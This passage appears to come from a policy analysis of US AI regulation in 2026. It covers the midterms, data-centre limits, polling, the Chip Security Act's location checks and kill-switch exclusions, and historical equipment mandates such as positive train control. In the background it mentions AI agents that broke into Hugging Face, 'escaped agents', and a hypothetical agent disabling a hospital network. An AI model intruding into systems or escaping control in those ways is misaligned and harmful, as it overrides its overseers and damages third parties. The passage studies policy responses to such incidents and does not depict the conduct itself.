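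The incidents also made it unusually easy for governments to focus on developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, the main models involved were closed, and the companies publicly accepted that their own systems were responsible. Governments could decide whom to question without first finding the chips. If an unknown group had used a downloaded model on smuggled hardware, a kill switch at a developer would have been much less attractive.

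President Trump opposed binding rules and told the United Nations in September that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He presented AI as a race with China and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A president with other views might have backed the Kill Switch Act, or a version of it, in July. The failure to pass a law in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what another government would do, but better evidence of what this one would do until January 2029.

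Other events also make it hard to say what the agents caused. Amodei's essay and Coxon's resignation increased support for regulation. In November, outages disrupted email, air travel and banking and revived fears about cyberattacks, although Clayton said officials had found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation. Five months, including a long election recess, is also a short time in which to judge Congress.

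### Limits on data centres

The only binding rules that spread widely in the autumn were restrictions on data centres. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Many of the measures are narrow. The most common type caps electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some restrictions last only 180 days. Others are severe, such as a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports.

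Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that residents of two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, voted about three to one for outright bans on data centers. The industry's opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require public hearings before the local government approved large projects.

Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about escaped agents. An organizer in northern Florida said that people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres, and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) places the campaigns in a long struggle over pollution in Black communities. The measures show that a majority can restrict computing power when its harms are local and visible, but not that people would accept, let alone want, a device that reports what a chip is doing.

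Local limits could also complicate a later chip mandate. If they slowed data-centre construction across the country, companies would install new chips more slowly, and the exempt chips already in use would provide a larger share of computing power for longer. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. The slowdown could be much smaller, because companies might build elsewhere and many of the limits apply only to data centres above a certain size.

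### What the polls can show

Polls from before and after July suggest broad concern about AI, but they don't show that the agent incidents caused it.

| Date in 2026 | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gallup | 70% of Americans disapproved of data centres |
| August | Heatmap | 75% opposed data centres in their community |
| October | Survey of registered voters | 66% wanted more AI regulation |
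| Just before the election | Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group | 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety |
| 3 November | NBC exit poll | 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress |

*The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) cites the Gallup result and adds that 72% of respondents mentioned the environment or quality of life. Opposition to data centres was therefore already high four months before the Hugging Face breach. The Heatmap figure is five points higher, but a different pollster asked a different question, so the gap may not reflect any change in opinion.

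The table has no earlier figures on regulation to compare with the later ones. The Alliance for Secure AI campaigns for AI safety laws, and few people would tell a pollster that they wanted a candidate who opposed safety. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill could give the same answer as one afraid of rogue agents. None of the results concerns chips. A politician could reasonably conclude from them that voters would welcome some AI regulation, but not which kind they would prefer.

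### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They will control committees, hearings and subpoenas from January 2027. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

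Democrats can't legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes, but expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that is tougher than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after their heavy election defeat, AI companies will soften their opposition, and Trump himself might sign the bill. The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) reports that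 Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo Bank, expects two years of confrontation and gridlock.

Gridlock seems more likely for a bill that has to pass by itself. Hashim's forecast requires Trump to reverse a position he repeated throughout the autumn. But Congress can attach a measure to a bill the president needs, such as the budget or the defence bill, and this route favours proposals with support in both parties. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives the best odds to children's online safety and chip export controls. It also suggests that comprehensive AI legislation may remain out of reach "absent a major AI incident". By that reasoning, a narrow chip mandate could still pass without such an incident.

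Democrats are already preparing those rules. Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable NIST standards and independent audits before release.

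Lieu, now the fourth-ranking House Democrat, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The bill was still in committee in late November.

The states may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general could bring suits like California's if an agent caused harm. State leaders who want quick results have good reason to copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

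Congress will also have a group ready to interpret the next incident. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran helps lead. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to consult industry, government and intelligence contacts, assess the cause and advise Congress on a response. If an agent disabled a hospital network in 2027, other members might first hear from the caucus whether the developer, the hospital or the chips were at fault.

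## What has moved the chip security bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act is the closest Congress has come to a chip mandate. By the start of December 2026 it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and the leaders of both parties in the House wanted chip restrictions in the final text. The act's supporters have mostly talked about smuggling and China rather than AI incidents, so its progress is weak evidence that a worse incident would help it pass.

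### From a Senate bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the act in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a companion bill the same month. They wanted to stop chips legally sold abroad from ending up in China. Cotton's version gave the Commerce Department six months to require location verification for exported AI chips.

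The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It allowed a year instead of six months and let Commerce accept inspections in place of location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, but it offers no direct evidence, and Rehman claims no legal expertise. In the same month as the vote, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China.

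On 28 June, Huizenga submitted the act as an amendment to the House defence bill, with another change. The March text had required chips to be secured "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would oblige Commerce to require mechanisms only as far as its own recommendations to Congress supported them, so the department could limit the requirements by recommending little.

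By the middle of July, senators were moving the act into the defence bill together with two other measures aimed at China. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make them. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move on 17 July, four days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the agents can't have been the reason for it.

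The act got a much more conspicuous push in the autumn. On 29 October, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang admitted to an affair and resigned, but the board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump lobbied its members. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang's return added momentum to the chip bills, and legislators circulated revised wording.

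Huang testified on 3 December before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. That day the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays from Politico.

House and Senate negotiators had not published a final defence bill by then, and they can drop provisions that the Senate's version includes. A year earlier, the Senate had included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling abroad. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports that negotiators left the act out of the final text.

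The chip bills' odds look better this time. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, guesses that the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing is up to 65%, though the Chip Security Act might not be among them.

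### What the act would require

The June text of the act is weaker than the tracking requirement for exported AI chips that supporters and journalists usually describe, because it allows a broader range of methods. The final wording may differ, but this version shows what the House sponsors were willing to accept.

The duty would apply to chips and computers that already fall under export controls on advanced computing, if their makers design or market them for data centres. Ordinary central processors and network switches would be exempt. A company would need a "chip security mechanism" when it exports such a product, sends it on to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. In export law, a transfer within a country means a change of user or purpose, so the act could cover an older chip abroad when its owner sells it, but not while it stays with the same owner for the same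 purpose.

Despite its name, a chip security mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips;
- periodic statements from an American-based company, or another operator that Commerce trusts, that it still has all its chips under secure control;
- location checks over the internet, using software or firmware and a trusted server;
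- another method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips to a forbidden country.

The act would create a chip mandate if Commerce required the location checks, but not if it chose only audits and statements, because the chips themselves would then report nothing. The text also allows different methods for different regions and companies, so Commerce might require inspections for an American cloud company's data centre in Japan and location checks for an unfamiliar buyer in Malaysia.

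Rehman criticizes the inspection option because "periodic" does not mean unannounced. A smuggler who knew when the auditors were coming could bring chips back for the day, or borrow some. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without asking Congress to change the law.

The timetable has two parts, one for methods that exist when the act becomes law and one for possible improvements.

| Time after the act becomes law | What Commerce must or may do |
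|---|---|
| Immediately | Start assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report its recommendations to Congress |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | Issue a final rule and require mechanisms for exports |
| 2 years, then every year for three more years | Study whether better mechanisms are needed, and report to Congress |
| Up to 2 years after completing a study | It may require the better mechanisms |

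If Trump signed the act at the end of 2026, the first requirements would be due by the end of 2027. The last of the studies would be due at the end of 2031, so a requirement based on it could come as late as the end of 2033. Commerce could act before any of these deadlines. The first rule must use techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, which in practice rules out waiting for new chips.

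Commerce would also gain the power to keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and to require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. The final rule may require companies to tell the department when they cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when they find signs of tampering. Violations would carry the existing penalties for illegal exports.

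The Commerce Secretary could waive any of these requirements only after finding that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that the department's existing powers have failed to deal with a substantial supply of foreign chips the act does not cover. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The act gives Congress no vote on the waiver, so an administration seeking one would mainly have to produce a plausible written justification.

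### How far this is from meters and off-switches

The act would not require chips to have a meter or a licence to run. Under its exclusions, it also does not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a device stop working outside an approved area.) The act also does not direct the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States.

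The act would therefore do nothing about the hospital attack if the AI agent ran in an American data centre. If the agent ran on exported chips in Singapore, the act would still provide no way to stop it. Commerce could look up the registered user, but that might be a cloud company with thousands of customers, and the register would not show which of them had started the agent.

Renting also lets Chinese developers, the main target of location checks, get around them even when the checks work, because a developer in China can use a chip over the internet while it stays in an approved building. Congress is therefore considering a separate Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate such rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In mid-November, Commerce issued an interim rule on the same problem.

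The later studies are the part of the act most likely to lead to something stronger. They must cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method the secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. An official could read those words broadly enough to study meters or operating licences. But the purposes listed for the studies are export compliance, detecting diversion, monitoring smugglers, keeping America's technological lead and making the first mechanisms work well, and they do not include preventing AI accidents.

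### What sponsors said before and after July 2026

The best opportunity to link the act to dangerous AI came shortly before the agent incidents. On 11 June, David Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee that Congress should pass a "historic package" of export-control bills. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) mentions both chip smuggling and Mythos, the Anthropic model whose cyber abilities had alarmed officials that spring.

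Feith uses Mythos twice in his argument. He first cites it to show the risks and opportunities of frontier AI at a time when large numbers of American chips seem to have reached China. He returns to it when answering the charge that export controls are inconsistent with light regulation at home, calling it a warning of how powerful AI-assisted hacking may become and saying he expects similar moments in biology. He concludes from this that the United States should not sell strategic technology to adversaries, just as it would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union.

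This is probably the most direct connection anyone in the debate has made between frightening AI capabilities and the chip bills. Feith reasons that the more dangerous AI becomes, the more important it is to keep the hardware from China, while American companies remain lightly regulated. If Mythos had caused a disaster in an American hospital, the same reasoning would have supported tighter export controls but no new requirements for chips in American data centres.

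Feith describes the Chip Security Act itself purely as an anti-smuggling measure. He cites an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, about 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. Smuggling on that scale is enough to justify the bill without Mythos.

Sponsors used much the same argument even after the agents had been in the news for months. In November, Foster wrote that it was "time to get it across the finish line" and shared a report about Nvidia's investigation of Huang. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren cited the scandal in calling for the AI Overwatch Act, and Senator Pete Ricketts cited Megaspeed in support of the Match Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), which collected these statements, does not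 report any sponsor mentioning the Hugging Face breach or any other AI incident.

The December hearings followed the same pattern. House members who had questioned Nvidia's leaders behind closed doors complained about the company's compliance with export law. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that made chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). In the Senate, Scott cited smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access by Chinese developers in his opening statement, and described AI as a race the United States must win.

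In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, promises to fight in the next Congress to rein in "unlimited development" of AI. She then sets that issue aside, saying that "no matter your view of AI regulation generally", no American she has met wants China's military to use American AI against the country. She could appeal to Republicans on chips because she was not asking them to agree with her about the dangers of AI.

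This is fairly strong evidence that AI incidents were not the argument that won support for the act, but weaker evidence about what legislators privately thought. Foster's 2025 proposal for operating licences suggests that he is interested in chip mechanisms beyond location tracking. In November he had good reason to talk about Nvidia, because raising the scandal was popular with both parties and wider chip controls were not.

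The incidents may also have helped indirectly. They kept AI in the news before an election that gave Democrats control of Congress, and Democratic leaders then pressed for the chip provisions. Groups concerned about AI safety, including the Alliance for Secure AI and the CAIS Action Fund, have promoted or supported export bills whose sponsors talk about China, and those groups might have had less influence without the incidents. But the act was already being added to the defence bill in July, and its prospects changed most clearly after the Nvidia scandal.

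### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, has called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". The engineering literature supports that objection if the association means mechanisms that a determined owner could not defeat. The objection is much weaker against the June text, in which the sponsors seem to have reduced the requirements in response to industry. That text allows the Commerce Department to accept audits and limits the first rule to techniques that already work.

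Foster says that Nvidia was more optimistic in private. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that the company had told him the tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster is a sponsor describing a private conversation, so his account alone should not settle the matter. Tracking could also be technically doable but still easy for a smuggler to defeat.

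Nvidia's own products now support the account. In 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can help locate its data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also plans to inspect chips at customers' premises after delivery.

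The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This shows that location checks can work at scale with customers who cooperate. The figure is also well below the lowest estimate of smuggled chips that Feith cites, although that estimate is in H100 equivalents, so the two are not strictly comparable. Nvidia has not disclosed what it would do to a cloud company that refused to cooperate.

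Huang told senators in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together. A legislator could take that as an argument for the act, but a lobbyist could answer that Nvidia is already doing much of what the act would require, so Congress can leave the details to the company. If Nvidia's commercial interests changed, however, it could drop its own policy much more easily than it could escape a legal duty.

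Nvidia has objected more firmly to kill switches and back doors. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible back doors in its H20 chip, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. That warning is reasonable for a system that can disable thousands of chips remotely, since anyone who stole its keys could do the same, but it applies much less to a reply that helps a server estimate a chip's location. The June text reflects this distinction by excluding kill switches from what it directs Commerce to require.

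That exclusion may reassure American companies but not foreign buyers. A government that buys American chips might worry that Washington would start with location checks and add an off-switch later. In 2025, before Congress had passed anything, Chinese regulators cited American proposals for chip tracking as grounds for questioning Nvidia.

### The warning from satellites

Opponents of strict export rules have an example of such a law going wrong. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-made satellite crashed shortly after launch. American companies helped examine Chinese launch failures, and members of Congress accused them of giving Beijing knowledge that could improve its missiles. In 1998 Congress used the annual defence bill to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons.

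The satellite and chip cases both combined a technology with military uses, American companies accused of helping China, anger in both parties and a defence bill that the president was likely to sign. After the satellite rules took effect, American manufacturers lost business abroad, and a European competitor sold satellites advertised as free of the restricted American parts. How much of that loss the rules caused is disputed. Congress restored the president's power to relax the rules in a defence bill signed in January 2013, more than 14 years after taking it away.

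If the comparison holds, trackers could persuade foreign customers to buy chips elsewhere, and Washington might take more than a decade to correct the mistake. But satellite buyers had good alternatives in Europe. Feith cites estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce about 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States, and that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Most foreign customers who dislike a location check will therefore have trouble replacing American chips for now, though they may have less trouble by the time Commerce considers stronger mechanisms.

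The Chip Security Act is also easier to adjust than the satellite law. Commerce would have to assess foreign competition every year, and it could choose among mechanisms or waive the requirements. It would also have to consider recommending looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms, which might increase sales. The satellite case is a better warning about a future mandate that requires remote disabling, because remote disabling would give foreign buyers a much stronger reason to switch suppliers.

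### Could an anti-smuggling law grow?

Supporters of wider chip controls can see the act as a foundation. If an incident happened in 2029, Commerce might already have a register of exported chips, approved location software, experienced staff and several studies of stronger mechanisms. Chip designers might have put the same software into every chip to avoid the cost of maintaining a separate version for the home market. Legislators could then extend the duty to American data centres by removing one exclusion. If the incident involved exported chips, Commerce could just tighten its existing rule.

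People who expect the law to stay narrow can point to the same exclusions. The act leaves Commerce's other export powers intact, but the department could not use those powers to require trackers on chips in ordinary domestic use. Congress would have to pass another law, and the coalition that put the act into the Senate's defence bill has never had to agree that AI itself is dangerous. Some Republicans who support location checks to counter China would oppose surveillance of American companies, and Nvidia would no longer be defending itself in a spy scandal.

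Requiring meters or off-switches would be harder than either of these extensions, because location software lacks most of what they need. Much also depends on what Commerce requires in its first rule, a decision that will get little public attention. If it chooses location checks, legislators responding to a later incident will have a working mechanism in many chips to build on, but if it relies on audits and company statements, they will have only inspection forms.

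## Which past disasters led to mandatory equipment

No AI disaster has yet forced Congress to decide whether to require new equipment, but disasters in other fields have. A law requiring automatic braking systems on trains came 34 days after a 2008 rail crash at Chatsworth, California. Congress also required collision-warning systems on airliners after a 1986 air crash over Cerritos, California, and double hulls on oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989. Security laws for connected devices followed the Mirai attacks of 2016, in which attackers used hijacked webcams and routers to knock major websites offline.

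Two other attacks did not force manufacturers to redesign their products. After the 2015 San Bernardino shootings, supporters of guaranteed police access to encrypted phones failed to pass a law requiring it. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the government put new duties on pipeline companies.

### The Chatsworth crash and the law that followed

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people and sent 102 to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed the commuter train's engineer, who had been texting on duty. Its *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 With Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* (2010) also concludes that a system called positive train control would have prevented the crash.

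Positive train control links equipment beside the track to a computer in the locomotive. The computer receives the speed limit and the point where the train must stop. It applies the brakes if the engineer is about to exceed the speed limit or pass the stopping point.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018), Congress asked regulators to study automatic train control in 1906, and in 1922 those regulators ordered 49 railroads to install early versions on about 5,000 miles of track. The NTSB first recommended studying a wider requirement in 1970, and in 1990 it put the technology on its list of most wanted safety improvements.

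The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, repeatedly declined to require positive train control because of the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* describes an advisory committee's estimate that the largest railroads would spend $1.2 billion to $7.8 billion over 20 years to avoid accidents costing about $500 million to $850 million. The regulator concluded in 2005 that normal cost-benefit principles could not justify a mandate.

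Earlier crashes had not led Congress to mandate positive train control. A 1996 collision in Maryland killed eight commuter passengers, and a 2002 collision between a freight train and another Metrolink train killed two people. By January 2021, the NTSB had investigated 154 accidents that positive train control could have prevented, with 305 deaths, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*. Most of these accidents happened before Congress acted.

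In 2005 a freight train in South Carolina ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train, causing a chlorine leak. The gas killed nine people and forced 5,400 from their homes for two weeks. The Congressional Research Service counts the accident among the reasons members of Congress introduced a rail safety bill in 2007.

Both houses had passed versions of the rail safety bill before the Chatsworth crash. The House passed its version by 377 votes to 38 in October 2007. The Senate passed its version, the *Railroad Safety Enhancement Act of 2008*, on 1 August 2008, six weeks before the crash. The two versions differed considerably from each other and from the final act.

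| | House version | Senate version | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to install the system | The largest railroads | Railroads with inadequate safety performance | The largest railroads and all regular intercity and commuter passenger services |
| Deadline | End of 2014, with a possible two-year extension | End of 2018, or earlier if the Transportation Secretary chose | End of 2015 |
| Penalty for missing it | None | None | Civil penalties |

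The *Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008*, which President George W. Bush signed on 16 October, bound commuter railroads by name and let the government fine those that failed to comply. The crash is a natural explanation for both changes, since it involved a commuter train, but negotiators may have settled some of the wording before it happened.

The Bush administration had called a fixed deadline "arbitrary" and said the technology was unproven. The railroads wanted to submit plans first and then agree on a firmer timetable. After 25 deaths, the bill passed despite these objections, though the administration and the railroads proved largely right about the timetable.

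Chatsworth therefore strongly supports Kingdon's idea that a crisis helps an existing proposal, but it is much weaker evidence that a crisis can create one. In those 34 days, Congress only had to finish a bill that had been moving for more than a year and drew on decades of recommendations.

### Twelve years to install it

The act specified what the system had to prevent and left the design to the railroads. *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains why this was hard. A working system needed more than 20 major components. Some existed before the act, but nobody had designed or tested them for this purpose, and engineers had to invent many of the others.

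The systems also had to work together, because American railroads run trains on each other's tracks. One large freight railroad told GAO that it had to decide whether each of 260 other railroads using its lines needed the equipment. Smaller companies struggled to buy parts from the few suppliers.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | A regulator identifies only four railroads as perhaps on schedule |
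| September 2015 | 20 of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed expect to finish one to five years late |
| October 2015 | Congress moves the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that meet certain conditions |
| Early 2018 | The system operates on 45% of freight-owned and 24% of passenger-owned track |
| End of 2018 | Four railroads have finished, and nearly all the rest receive extensions |
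| 29 December 2020 | The system operates on all 57,536 required miles |

The figures for early 2018 come from Insurance Journal (2018), and those for the end of that year from GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020). The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the railroads had finished the work before the statutory deadline. They finished two days before the final deadline, but five years after the first one.

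Congress granted the 2015 extension less than six months after an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia and killed eight passengers. The NTSB found that positive train control would have prevented that accident too. Most of the industry had said it could not meet the deadline, and Congress did not enforce it even after another disaster of the same kind. The fines were also modest. The regulator had said a railroad could be fined $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish a section of track, while the whole programme would cost about $14 billion.

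The mandate also shrank. It covered about 70,000 miles of track when it passed, but railroads could avoid it on some lines by rerouting their most toxic cargo. The regulator accepted a change that removed about 10,000 miles. The later total of 57,536 counts route miles, so it may not be exactly comparable. The federal government helped cover the cost with about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

Between the act's passage and 2018, the NTSB investigated 22 accidents that the system could have prevented. Two of them, an Amtrak derailment in Washington state in December 2017 and a collision in South Carolina two months later, happened on lines where railroads had not yet finished installing the equipment.

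Even a complete positive train control system does little to prevent most railway deaths, because it was not designed to protect trespassers or people at level crossings, who accounted for 95% of the 7,695 deaths in one ten-year period. Congress spent heavily to prevent a less common kind of accident, one of which had just killed 25 people. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of chip mandates, because Congress acted despite an unfavourable cost-benefit analysis that had stopped the regulator for years.

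### Aircraft, tankers and webcams

The Cerritos collision also led to an equipment mandate. On 31 August 1986, a small private plane hit an Aeroméxico airliner approaching Los Angeles, killing 82 people, 15 of them on the ground. Federal engineers were already testing a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend, and the NTSB had urged the aviation regulator to speed up the work. Sixteen months after the crash, Congress required airliners with more than 30 seats to have the system by the end of 1991. It later allowed an extension to the end of 1993.

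Putting the system in the airliner would have been only a partial solution. The private plane's transponder, a radio device that answers radar signals, did not report altitude, so the airliner's system could have warned of traffic but could not have worked out whether the pilots should climb or descend. Regulators therefore also required altitude-reporting transponders in aircraft flying near major airports, including many small private planes.

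The main problem with requiring double hulls on oil tankers was the existing fleet. President Carter had proposed double bottoms for new tankers in 1977, but the government had not required them when the Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled more than 10 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act became law on 18 August 1990. It phased in double hulls and banned some tankers from the waters where the spill happened, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of events that activists have used to argue for regulation.

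A second hull would probably have made the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill smaller without preventing it. Adding one to an old tanker was difficult, so the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased out single-hulled tankers by size and age. Most had to stop carrying oil to American ports by 2010, and some could continue until 2015. The government had no authority over foreign shipyards, but it could bar the ships they built from American ports. The act also made shipowners liable for more of the damage and required them to plan for spills. A government responding to an AI disaster could likewise regulate both chips and models in the same law.

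Mirai is the weakest of the four cases because the event is only loosely linked to the laws. The malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders, many of which still used their factory passwords. On 21 October 2016, an attack launched from such devices made Twitter, Netflix and other services hard to reach for much of the day. In January 2015, the Federal Trade Commission had issued non-binding advice to manufacturers to build security into connected devices from the start.

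Almost two years after the attack, California passed a law on passwords for connected devices that people can log in to from outside a local network. Since January 2020, each of these devices must have a unique password or make its owner choose a new one. Legislators were also worried about other problems with connected devices, such as toys that recorded children. In December 2020, Congress passed a narrower law setting standards for devices bought by federal agencies. Britain banned common default passwords from April 2024.

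These laws required a feature that manufacturers could add cheaply in software, much like the simplest location check for chips. They did not affect the webcams already in people's homes. Many of the manufacturers were Chinese, but California could still regulate what they sold in the state.

### Two attacks that led to no device mandate

The San Bernardino case involved a mechanism that would help investigators but would not have prevented the attack. On 2 December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people, and the FBI later recovered a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used. In February 2016, a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock it. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would endanger all its customers.

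The government dropped the case on 28 March, after the FBI found another way into the phone. In April, Republican Senator Richard Burr and Democratic Senator Dianne Feinstein published a draft bill that would have required companies to provide readable data when a court ordered it. Congress never passed the bill.

The attack met nearly all the conditions that are supposed to produce legislation. It was deadly and frightening, the FBI had been complaining about encryption for more than a year, and a single American company could have made the change. But access to the phone could not have prevented the deaths on 2 December. Security experts also warned that the proposed change would help criminals as well as police, and the urgency passed once the FBI got into the phone without Apple's help.

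The Colonial Pipeline attack led to binding rules faster than any of the others. The company halted its pipeline on 7 May 2021 and began restarting it five days later. On 27 May, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, announced that operators would have to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and appoint someone to coordinate their security. A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware and other attacks.

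The TSA had previously relied on voluntary guidelines, but it already had the power to issue emergency directives, so it did not have to wait for Congress. It did not need a new device either. Colonial's chief executive told senators that the attackers had used an old account protected only by a password, and companies could already buy products that added a second check. Colonial had not used one on that account, and the government responded by regulating pipeline operators.

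### The six cases compared

Several entries in the table are judgements, especially those about prevention.

| Event | Did the device exist? | Had an official body recommended it? | Would it have prevented the event? | Could the regulator reach the makers? | Event to law | Law to installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerritos, 1986 | In testing | Yes | Possibly, with a better transponder in the other plane | Yes, through airlines | 16 months | 6 years |
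| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Yes | Yes, in a similar form | No, but the spill would probably have been smaller | Yes, through ports | 17 months | Up to 24 years |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | Only some components | Yes, for decades | Yes | Yes, through railroads | 34 days | 12 years |
| Mirai, 2016 | Yes | Only in general terms | Probably, if most devices had it | Partly, through sales | 2 years (California) | 15 months for new devices |
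| San Bernardino, 2015 | No | The FBI had asked for access | No | Yes | No law | None |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Yes | In voluntary guidelines | Probably | Not needed | 3 weeks (directive) | Days to months |

San Bernardino differs from the other cases most clearly on prevention. In each of the four cases that led to a device mandate, a legislator could explain in a sentence how the device would have stopped or reduced the harm. The explanation only had to be roughly right, as the Exxon Valdez shows.

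Whether the device already existed had much less effect on the law than on what happened after the law passed. Congress ordered the railroads to install a system in 2008, when they could not buy a working one, and the government regulated Colonial's operators even though they could buy what they needed.

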